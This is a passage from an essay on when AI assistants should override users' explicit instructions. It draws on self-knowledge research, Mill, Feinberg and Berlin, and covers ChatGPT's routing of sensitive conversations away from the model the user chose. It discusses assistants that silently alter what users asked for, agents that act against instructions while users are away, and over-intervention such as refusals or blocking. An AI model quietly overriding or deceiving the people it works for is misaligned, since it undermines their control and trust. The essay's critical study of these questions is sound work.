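*When History Overrides Intent* then tested how people respond, using a scripted assistant and 360 participants. In a fictional scenario, each participant backed a startup, later decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 53 of 60 sent the letter. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, 45 of 60 sent it, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they meant to cancel. Participants rated this assistant no more inclined to question their decision than the one that complied.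 Assistants that objected openly, or asked permission to give a view, never caused anyone to send the wrong letter, but only 47 to 61% of their users sent any letter.

Even when the assistant simply complied with their instruction to cancel, 26 of 60 participants said at the end that they would rather suspend than cancel. This result favours an assistant that doubts a change of mind. However, the participants had no real money at stake and may not have cared much either way. Each history was also a single scripted conversation, so months of real memory might affect a model differently.

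The user in version C is in the founder's position, because her latest instruction goes against her old messages. A system that learned her purposes from those messages can't tell a change of mind from an error, since both depart from the pattern. A longer record doesn't help, because it shows more precisely what she used to want and so makes the new instruction look even more out of character.

High accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 94 of a user's 100 instructions fit her past pattern. Of the other six, five reflect a real change of mind and one is a slip. An assistant that always trusts the pattern will be right about what she wants 95 times in 100. But it will override her only in the six cases where her instruction conflicts with the pattern, and it will be wrong in five of them. An average over all of a person's answers, like those in the studies of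 copies, doesn't show how well a system predicts the answers that person has just changed.

Sometimes a user does want an assistant to hold her to what she said earlier. *When History Overrides Intent* describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant reminded him of the rule and declined, and he was delighted. He had made the rule himself and could presumably cancel it with a sentence. The user in version C made no such rule when she complained about her field, so the assistant would be making one for her out of her complaints.

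The history is still useful for the letter she asked for. GPT-5.5 wrote every message the executive wanted, and each time he invited its opinion, it gave one based on their earlier conversation. An assistant in version C could likewise finish the application properly and mention what she said in March. It could also use the months of messages to choose which parts of her old jobs to describe, since she has told it which ones she enjoyed.

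## How often are people wrong about what they want?

The studies of digital twins counted a prediction as correct when it matched what the person said about herself. For nearly fifty years, psychologists have collected evidence that such statements can be badly wrong. People misjudge why they acted, how they will feel and what they are like, and perhaps also what they are trying to do. An instruction to an assistant depends more on some of these than on others.

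### Giving the wrong reason

In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and told an interviewer which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected it, nearly everyone said no.

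In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this and similar studies to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then were asked to name things such as a detergent. Seeing a related pair doubled the rate of the expected answers (such as "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said their mother used Tide, or they liked the box.

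Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. They gave students a passage from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted it would have almost the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no better than outsiders' guesses.

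Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, so their experiments can't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were generally no more accurate than people's reports. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that an assistant relying on common sense about why people do things would do better than the people themselves. An assistant that knew the results of such experiments might do better, at least in the situations they tested.

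Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. In 2006, Hall, Johansson and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

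Someone can be wrong about why she wants something and still want it. Suppose the user in the cover-letter case says she is cutting the paragraph to save space, when the real reason is that a friend's joke about eternal students embarrassed her. Her explanation is false, but she does want the paragraph gone. If an assistant points out that the letter has plenty of room, it addresses only her stated reason, and she may well repeat the instruction.

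### Defending a choice they didn't make

The experiments on stockings and detergents showed patterns across groups, so they couldn't show which individuals had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify such individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

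Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They detected at most 26%, even counting everyone who reported a suspicion later. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look, but not when the two faces looked less alike. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some named features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photo looked solemn.

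Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*, and it also appears beyond the laboratory studies with portraits. Hall and colleagues (2010) had people taste two jams or smell two teas, choose one, and then sample it again after a secret swap. Participants detected at most a third of the swaps overall, and at most half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions.

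These experiments don't show that the original choices were mistakes. The participant who pointed at the blonde woman presumably did find her more attractive, then lost track of the choice within seconds. She had little reason to remember it, since she would never meet either woman. Choice blindness is better evidence that people fail to notice substitutions, which is a reason for assistants not to override users silently. If an assistant keeps the doctorate in the letter without telling the user, she may miss it, and may even explain why she put it there if somebody asks.

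### Predicting how something will feel

Mistakes about future feelings weaken the best-judge claim more, because people choose jobs, homes and holidays partly by how they expect to feel about them. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe the *impact bias*: people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. They do so even when they know what the event will be like and are calm when they predict. For instance, students overestimated how much the result of a housing lottery would affect their happiness.

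Wilson and Gilbert's research suggests two reasons people misjudge how an event will make them feel. They concentrate on the event and forget that other things, such as friends and deadlines, will also occupy them. They also overlook how good they are at making sense of disappointments. For example, someone who doesn't get a job may decide within a month that the commute would have been unbearable.

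Researchers disagree about the size of the bias. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that much of it comes from how researchers ask their questions. Participants predicted how they would feel after an event, and researchers later asked how they felt in general, without mentioning the event. Most participants had taken the first question to be about how they would feel when thinking about the event. When both questions clearly concerned feelings about the event, such as an exam grade, the predictions were accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013).

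Even if Levine and colleagues are right, the bias can still mislead people when they make decisions. A user may correctly predict that she will be delighted whenever she thinks about a new job, but she will spend most of the day thinking about other things. If she is choosing the job to be happier in general, she needs to predict her general mood.

People can overestimate or underestimate their future feelings and desires. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists both the tendency to expect stronger feelings than one turns out to have and *future anhedonia*, the belief that a pleasure or pain will be milder in the future than it would be now. It also lists *projection bias*, the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will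 want ice cream later in the week. General evidence that people forecast badly is therefore not enough to determine whether an assistant should adjust a particular user's forecast up or down.

### Asking a stranger instead

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, and others saw only how much another woman from the same university had enjoyed meeting him. Those who had only the stranger's rating predicted more accurately. The sample was small, with 25 predictions, but the result was the same when 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the gain in accuracy at 30 to 60%.

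Of the findings here, this one most strongly challenges the best-judge claim where AI is concerned. A language model has learned from a huge number of accounts of what it was like to change careers, move abroad or buy a boat. If one stranger's report can be more accurate than a person's imagination, thousands of reports might be more accurate still.

A simple model shows how much more. Suppose everyone's enjoyment of an experience equals the average reaction plus a personal difference, and these differences typically amount to *s* points on a 100-point scale. If the user predicts her own enjoyment by averaging the reports of *n* strangers, her typical error is:

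s × √(1 + 1/n)

With *s* at 10 points (an invented figure), one stranger's report is typically off by about 14 points and the average of a thousand reports by about 10. Averaging more reports cancels out the strangers' peculiarities but not her own. If she typically misjudges her own reactions by 20 points, even one stranger's report is more accurate than her imagination. If she misjudges them by 8, she should trust her imagination. Reports should therefore work best for experiences that affect most people similarly, like a root canal or a five-minute date with a pleasant man. People's reactions to leaving academic life probably differ much more. An assistant could reduce the error by using reports from people who resemble the user, but it would have to know which resemblances matter.

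Gilbert went further in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), saying that someone else's enjoyment is a better guide than "knowing anything about the experience itself". His experiment compared it only with a profile and a photograph, which tell a woman little about how much she will enjoy a conversation. Walsh and Ayton (2009) note that predictions improved when people had only the other person's feelings to go on. A user deciding about a job usually knows something about the work, so the assistant's reports of other people's feelings would have to be a better guide than that knowledge, or add to it.

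The obvious use for such reports is to pass them on, as Mill would have wanted, but people tend to undervalue them. Of the women in the speed-dating study, 75% believed that the profile and photograph would have given them a more accurate forecast than such a report, and 84% believed this about a future date with a different man. They may have assumed that a profile would contain more than it did. Still, if users routinely ignore good evidence about how they will feel, telling them about it won't always help, which is an argument for doing more than telling them. But better advice might be enough in some cases. Walsh and Ayton cite work in which people made less biased forecasts after exercises that drew their attention to how they adapt to illness.

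The forecast also covers only part of what the user cares about. Suppose an assistant knows from many reports that people who take a certain nursing job enjoy their first year less than they expected. The user may accept this and still want the job because she wants to be useful or needs the visa. A good forecast of enjoyment is evidence about one consequence of her choice, but not about how much that enjoyment should count.

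### What other people can see

Friends can also judge some of a person's traits better than the person can. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She then checked the ratings against tests designed to show how the participants really behaved. The participants were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, but their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. Strangers judged traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, about as well as the friends and the participants themselves did.

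Vazire attributes the pattern to how easily others can observe a trait and how much people mind having or lacking it. A person can hide her worry from her friends but not from herself. Being clever matters to most people's self-esteem, so they judge their own cleverness less fairly than their friends do.

An assistant that has read a user's drafts has some of the friend's advantage. It may well judge her writing better than she does, and could usefully tell her that she is underselling it. But it lacks some of the friend's evidence, because it hasn't watched her run a meeting or deal with a difficult relative. Vazire's results suggest that it should be slow to contradict her when she says that a job would make her anxious.

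### Which mistakes can spoil an instruction

Most of these findings concern something other than what a person is trying to achieve now:

| What people misjudge | An instruction depends on it when |
| --- | --- |
| The causes of their behaviour | The user would drop the instruction if her stated reason turned out to be false |
| Their future feelings | She is choosing something mainly for how it will feel |
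| Their own traits | The plan requires an ability or temperament she may lack |
| Their present aims | Always |

The request to delete the paragraph depends mainly on the last row and on facts about employers that none of these psychologists studied. The decision to apply for the job depends more on the second and third rows, since the user presumably expects to like the work and be able to do it. Psychology therefore gives an assistant more reason to question a career plan than a requested edit.

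None of the five bodies of research directly shows that people are often wrong about their present aims. Research on choice blindness comes closest, but it shows people forgetting an unimportant preference after acting on it. Evidence may be lacking partly because the question is hard to study. Researchers can compare a forecast with a later feeling, or a self-rating with behaviour on a test. But to show that someone is wrong about what she is trying to do, they need a measure of her aims that is more trustworthy than her own report, and the rival accounts of self-knowledge suggest there may not be one.

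### Sunstein's case against Mill

In *Why Nudge?* (2014), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats Mill's claim that people know best what is good for them as a factual one, and argues that behavioural research shows it is often false. People give the present too much weight, so they put off saving. They overlook less obvious costs when they buy things, such as the electricity a cheap fridge will use. They are too optimistic about their own risks and handle probabilities badly. Sunstein concludes that Mill's claim can't support a ban on paternalism, and that people should judge a policy by whether it improves people's lives.

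Sunstein mostly wants to correct people's means and leave their ends alone, and he prefers *nudges*, which steer people without taking options away. His model is a satellite navigation system, which suggests a route to the driver's chosen destination but lets her ignore it. Other nudges include calorie labels and pension schemes that enrol workers automatically but let them leave. He doesn't rule out mandates, but he thinks nudges are usually better when nobody else is at risk.

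Sunstein's preferred tools would not override a user's explicit choice. A warning is like an assistant complying while flagging its doubt. Automatic pension enrolment applies to workers who haven't said what they want, so it resembles an assistant interpreting what a user left unsaid. Enrolling a worker who had opted out would be an override, and would need a stronger argument than the evidence that people procrastinate.

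### What the corrector would have to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman had already answered this argument in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), and they extended their answer in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that people are biased. But they argue that anyone trying to make people better off by their own standards needs to know what those standards are, how large each person's bias is, and in which situations it operates. They compare this to Hayek's problem for central planners, because in both cases the knowledge exists only in scattered pieces.

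A person's true preferences are the hardest part to establish. Suppose a man resolves at breakfast to skip dessert, then orders it at dinner. A behavioural economist may call the order a mistake because the man gave immediate pleasure too much weight at dinner, but he may instead have given it too little at breakfast. The inconsistency shows that he changed his mind, but not which judgment reflects what he really wants. Version C has the same problem, since the user's complaints in March conflict with her application in June.

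It is also hard to know how strong a bias is in a particular user. An experiment gives an average for its participants, and the user may have less of the bias or none. She may also have dealt with it already. Someone who knows that she overspends may leave her bank card at home, and an assistant that also limits her spending would be correcting for the same bias a second time.

Biases can also offset one another. The user who wants to open a restaurant may overestimate her chances of success and, because of the impact bias, how miserable failure would make her. Together, the two errors might lead her to a sensible decision. An assistant that corrected only her optimism could talk her out of a plan worth trying.

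Rizzo and Whitman wrote mainly about public policy, and an assistant can avoid some of their objections by asking the user, for example, whether she has already allowed for her optimism. An assistant also doesn't need complete knowledge to correct her, since doctors and friends often improve people's decisions without it. But the objection still holds against overriding a user's choice just because experiments show that people are biased, since those experiments don't show whether her particular choice is wrong.

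### When the assistant changes what the user wants

If an assistant overrides a user and she is glad afterwards, that does not prove the assistant was right about what she really wanted. She may have made the best of the result, as people do after disappointments, or the assistant may have changed what she wants.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014). The experimenters gave participants the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. Participants explained why they liked it, then chose between the same pairs again. They were now more likely to choose the face they had first rejected. An experimenter who asked only at the end would have concluded that they had been given the face they preferred.

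Conversations with assistants can influence people far more than a card trick does. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for three kinds of distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic illustrates them with someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her false ideas about which other roles would suit her, or lead her to care more about titles and pay than she really does. It might also write a cover letter that stresses qualifications she isn't confident in and leaves out her real motives, and she might send it unchanged.

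A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Researchers usually can't see a user's values or what she does next, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion.

| Severe potential for distorting | Rate |
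| --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that distortion had happened were rare. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not tell the assistant.

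These users had usually asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and accepted the answer. Claude hadn't overridden them, so the study is poor evidence about how often overrides go wrong. It does provide good evidence that people hand over judgments about their own lives, and that some later regret it.

*Who's in Charge?* also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

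People who click a rating button aren't typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The classifier is also imperfect. In a separate test on invented conversations, the grading model sometimes graded identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant added a phrase like "but you know best". Even so, the ratings give developers reason to worry about training assistants on user approval. In the same test, researchers used a model trained to predict people's preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Its picks were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as answers chosen at random.

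Approval after an override is evidence that the override was right only to the extent that users approve of right overrides more often than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes 1,000 overrides and half of them are wrong. Users approve of 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, because they have made the best of it, changed their minds or never noticed. They then approve of 825 overrides in total, even though 500 were wrong. In this example, a user's disapproval is stronger evidence than her approval. Approval raises the probability that the assistant was right from 50% to only 55%, while disapproval lowers it to 29%.

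A developer could get better evidence by recording what users want before the assistant can influence them. It could also compare users whose choices the assistant overrode with similar users whose choices were left alone. If both groups are equally pleased, their approval is no evidence that the overrides helped.

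## What if the user lacks a fact or is not in a state to decide?

General evidence that people misjudge themselves rarely shows that a particular instruction is a mistake. An assistant has a better reason to step in when it knows a specific fact the user has missed, or when the user seems too upset or confused to think clearly. Mill allowed interference in both situations, but his example of an unsafe bridge shows that he allowed it only within narrow limits.

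### The unsafe bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, an official sees a man about to cross a bridge that the official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, the official may seize him and turn him back. In Mill's view this does not really infringe the man's liberty, since being free means doing what one wants, and nobody on his way across a river wants to end up in it. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, the official may warn the man but not hold him, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. (Mill excepts children and people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect.)

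The official may use force because three things are true:

1. He knows the man's end, or enough of it. Hardly anyone wants to fall into a river.
2. The fact that the man lacks is decisive. Crossing will defeat his end, and not merely put it at risk.
3. The official can't tell him in time.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, points out that the official can't be certain of the man's purpose either, since the man may want to fall in. Feinberg takes Mill to mean that the official is still right to stop him long enough to warn him, because most people wouldn't want to fall in, but must let him go if he still wants to cross after hearing the warning.

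Feinberg also lists what a sensible person would weigh before taking a risk: how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much the goal is worth to her, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. An assistant may know more than the user about most of these, but not about what the goal is worth to the user. Feinberg thinks a heart patient may reasonably go on working hard at something important, even though living quietly would probably prolong the patient's life.

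Mill treats the sale of poison in a similar way. The law may require a warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the bottle contains poison. But if every buyer needed a doctor's certificate, people with a legitimate use for the poison would always pay more and sometimes couldn't get it at all. An assistant can mention a risk in one sentence, as the label does, but if it demands a justification for every odd request, it obstructs legitimate uses as the certificate would.

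### Telling the user about the rule

In version B of the cover-letter case, the employer states on its website that it rejects letters that omit the candidate's highest degree. The assistant can safely assume that the user wants the job. The rule is nearly decisive, though the hiring manager may have told her to ignore it. But the assistant can tell her about the rule, since they are already talking. Keeping the paragraph in without telling her would be like holding the man on the riverbank without telling him about the bridge.

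An agent that works while the user is away may be unable to tell her what it finds. Suppose she instructs it to pay the deposit on a flat at six o'clock, then boards a plane. Just before six, the agent finds the landlord's account on her bank's list of known frauds. She doesn't want to pay a thief, and the agent can't reach her. Holding the payment and leaving her a message is closest to seizing the man, because she can still pay when she lands. Sending the money to a different account that the agent believes is the landlord's would go much further, since she might never get it back.

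Waiting is sometimes as irreversible as acting. Suppose the agent has to submit the job application by midnight, discovers the rule at 11:58, and can't wake the user. Cutting the paragraph will probably lose her the job, and missing the deadline certainly will. This is version B's strongest case for an override, as long as the agent tells her afterwards what it did. The override would still be a mistake if the manager had told her to leave the doctorate out.

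The agent could often have avoided the problem by asking, before she went to bed, what to do if something came up. Mill's official just happened to be near the bridge, but a developer decides how its agent works. If the developer builds an agent that never asks such questions, having no time to warn her is a poor excuse.

### When telling her doesn't help

A warning is useful only if the assistant has understood the user's situation and the user takes the warning in. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested whether this happens with medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

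When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always adopt a model's correct suggestions.

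Even if people overlook good advice, it doesn't follow that the assistant should act on it for them. The models scored 94.9% when they had the complete description, but an assistant acting on what users typed would have lacked the symptoms they left out. Even with every symptom, the models chose the wrong kind of care in more than four cases in ten. The participants were also imagining an illness they didn't have. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions.

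### Feinberg's test of whether a choice is voluntary

Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a general test. A person takes a risk fully *voluntarily* when she knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, neurotic compulsion, excitement, alcohol and immaturity all make a choice less voluntary. In the extreme case, a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt hasn't chosen to eat arsenic.

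Feinberg accepts only soft paternalism, so the state may step in only if a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or briefly to check whether it is. He imagines John Doe, who is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. Anyone may stop Doe by force, because hardly anyone would freely choose to do that. A tribunal must then look for evidence that Doe is calm and competent and still wants to go ahead, to find out whether the choice is really his. It may not stop him merely because the choice is foolish.

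A person's confused state isn't enough to justify interference either. Feinberg would let a drunk man walk home along a safe road. Likewise, an assistant that suspects a user has been drinking has no reason to refuse her a playlist.

Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's later book, *Harm to Self*, asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough". The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. If a user makes a request on a whim, an assistant has more reason to check with her before wiring her savings abroad than before deleting a paragraph from a draft.

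Feinberg applies the test to a patient who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient denies that the drug is harmful, the doctor's view of the medical facts prevails in law, and the patient would be taking the drug out of ignorance. If he wants the drug *because* it will harm him, his wish is so strange that the state may stop him until a panel is satisfied that he is choosing freely. If he accepts the harm for the sake of intense pleasure, and this is his settled philosophy and involves nobody else, Feinberg says the state may not declare that philosophy unsound. But he would presume that the choice was not free if the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a painful death.

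An assistant could misuse the part of the test about ignorance by calling a user's choice uninformed, and overriding it, whenever they disagreed about a fact. Feinberg's doctor can rely on established medical knowledge about a drug. No comparable expertise exists about how a particular manager will read a particular letter, and the user may know more about him than the assistant does. The doctor also refuses openly, and Feinberg doesn't suggest that he give the patient a sugar pill and say it is the drug.

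In version C, no part of the test supports overriding the user. She is an adult who knows what the job involves, and nobody is making her apply. Months of complaints about a field don't show that she is in no state to choose a job in it.

### Can an assistant detect these conditions from text?

A missing fact is the easiest problem to check for, because the assistant can state the fact and see how the user responds. If she already knew it, she has only read an unnecessary sentence.

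It is hard to tell from text whether a user is acting under compulsion. A request to move a user's savings into her partner's account could be worded the same whether she is sorting out the household finances or her partner is standing behind her and dictating. Asking her might not help, since he would read the question too. Inner compulsion is also hard to detect. Someone with a gambling addiction may ask about tonight's odds in the same words as someone who bets once a year, although a long record of conversations could reveal the difference.

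OpenAI has been developing a system that predicts whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT defaults to a more protected version when the system isn't confident about someone's age. Some adults therefore get the version meant for teenagers. They can correct the mistake by proving their age, but someone whom an assistant wrongly takes to be distressed has no document that proves otherwise.

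Acute distress is also rare, so detectors raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages (both rates are invented). In a million messages, it would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 9,995, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be right. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

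How much these errors matter depends on what the assistant does about its suspicion:

| The assistant suspects | If it is wrong and overrides her | If it misses a real case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | It spoils a choice she had good reason to make | She makes a mistake that one sentence could have prevented |
| Compulsion | It refuses someone who is acting freely | It helps the person who is pressuring her |
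| Immaturity | An adult gets a teenager's service | A child gets material meant for adults |
| Acute distress | Someone who is merely sad loses the help she chose | Someone in danger gets a careless answer |

Missing a suicidal crisis is so much worse than an unwanted change of tone that a developer can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid it. This reasoning supports mild responses, such as a gentler reply or a helpline number, much more strongly than drastic ones.

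### When ChatGPT switched models

ChatGPT lets users choose which of several models answers them. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a *reasoning model*, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. It would do this whichever model the user had selected. Under the definitions used here, selecting a model is an explicit choice, so the switch is an override.

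By the end of the month, the company had begun testing the system and users had noticed. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that only users who asked would clearly see the switch, and that the new description covered much more than acute distress. The German news site heise added, in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

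TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users objected to losing the model they preferred. On OpenAI's forum, the post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* complained that GPT-5 kept answering instead of the older GPT-4o, and that this changed the tone and depth of creative and emotional writing. Another user, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, wanted an opt-out or a way to lock a chat to the model they were paying for. We can't tell from these posts how many people the system misjudged.

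OpenAI had serious reasons for the switch. heise mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT helped a teenager kill himself, including by offering help with a suicide note. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is over a million people. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though their agreement with each other about which answers were desirable was only between 71 and 77%.

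The comparison is better evidence for the later switches than for the early ones. OpenAI released the update on 3 October, after the complaints had begun, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 92% of a set of difficult mental-health conversations, and the previous version in only 27%. But the router was mostly meant to use reasoning models, which may have done better than this previous version.

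Mill's bridge example doesn't fit a suicidal user well, because that person may want to fall into the river. Feinberg's test fits better. He holds that others should presume a wish to die is nonvoluntary until there is evidence otherwise, which would justify a brief intervention. Changing the model for one reply is a very mild intervention, and it would be absurd to ask someone in a crisis to choose between two models.

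Feinberg's argument doesn't extend to everything sensitive or emotional. A user writing a poem about her late father may be sad and still capable of choosing a model. She may also have chosen GPT-4o weeks earlier, when she was calm. Being distressed now doesn't make that choice nonvoluntary, though she may have made it without knowing that the model handled crises worse. OpenAI could have told her this when she selected it.

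OpenAI could also have labelled every switched reply from the start. Users later saw such labels. The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation of a note that sometimes appears under a reply, saying that GPT-5 wrote the reply and that some sensitive conversations go to models that take extra care. A note like this tells the user about an override she might otherwise miss, so she can at least take her poem elsewhere.

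Other changes concerned the quality of replies and the detection of risk. OpenAI said that by October 2025 the router was sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or let ChatGPT choose. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to another for a limited time. OpenAI explained that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress.

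In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the new methods improved its score for safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, which is reassuring about most conversations. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an average can hide the effect on the few users whose mistaken summaries carry over into later conversations.

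The October and May announcements don't mention the opt-out that users had asked for. An opt-out would have a real drawback, because some of the people who used it would later be in danger. But without one, even a calm user has no equivalent of Doe's tribunal, so she can't show that the system has misjudged her and get her chosen model back.

### Berlin's warning about the "real" self

People who override someone for her own good are tempted to add that she would have agreed. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) warns about where this can lead, but he accepts that it is sometimes right to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue themselves if they knew more. Anyone who coerces people for this reason claims to know their needs better than they do, and may be correct.

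Berlin objects to the further claim that these people *already* want the goal because a hidden "real" self has chosen what the visible person is resisting. Their protests then stop counting, and whoever is coercing them can even call them free. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, whom Berlin considered a genuine liberal, defined true freedom as the power to make the best of oneself. Berlin asks who decides what is best, and for which self, and warns that many tyrants could use the definition to justify coercion.

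Mill comes close to this reasoning when he says that seizing the man on the bridge doesn't really infringe his liberty. More accurately, the official briefly coerces him for a good reason. But Mill's claim about the man's desires is credible here, because nearly anyone would admit to not wanting to fall into a river, and the official can check by asking him a moment later. The official corrects the man's belief about the bridge without overriding his values, and after the warning the man can again say for himself what he wants.

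An assistant in version C that claims the user doesn't "really" want the job meets none of these conditions. The purpose it has inferred conflicts with what she is plainly trying to do, it knows no decisive fact that she lacks, and it could ask her. If it also treats her denial as a sign of self-deception, nothing she says can prove it wrong. Quietly weakening her letter would be even worse. Berlin argues that deceiving people, even for their own benefit, treats their purposes as less important than the deceiver's.

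Feinberg's test can also bring back the idea of a "real" self. He writes that a person's nonvoluntary choices are as alien to him as someone else's. Arneson thinks this is an exaggeration, because a man who impulsively races his car along a foggy road may be acting in character, and may be proud of being that sort of person. Suppose a user tells her assistant at two in the morning to send her boss a furious resignation. She can't easily take it back, so the assistant has good reason to ask whether she would rather send it at nine. But if she says no, and nothing suggests that she is more than angry, it shouldn't hold the email back because it imagines a calmer version of her would want that.

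## How reliable must an assistant be before overriding a choice helps the user?

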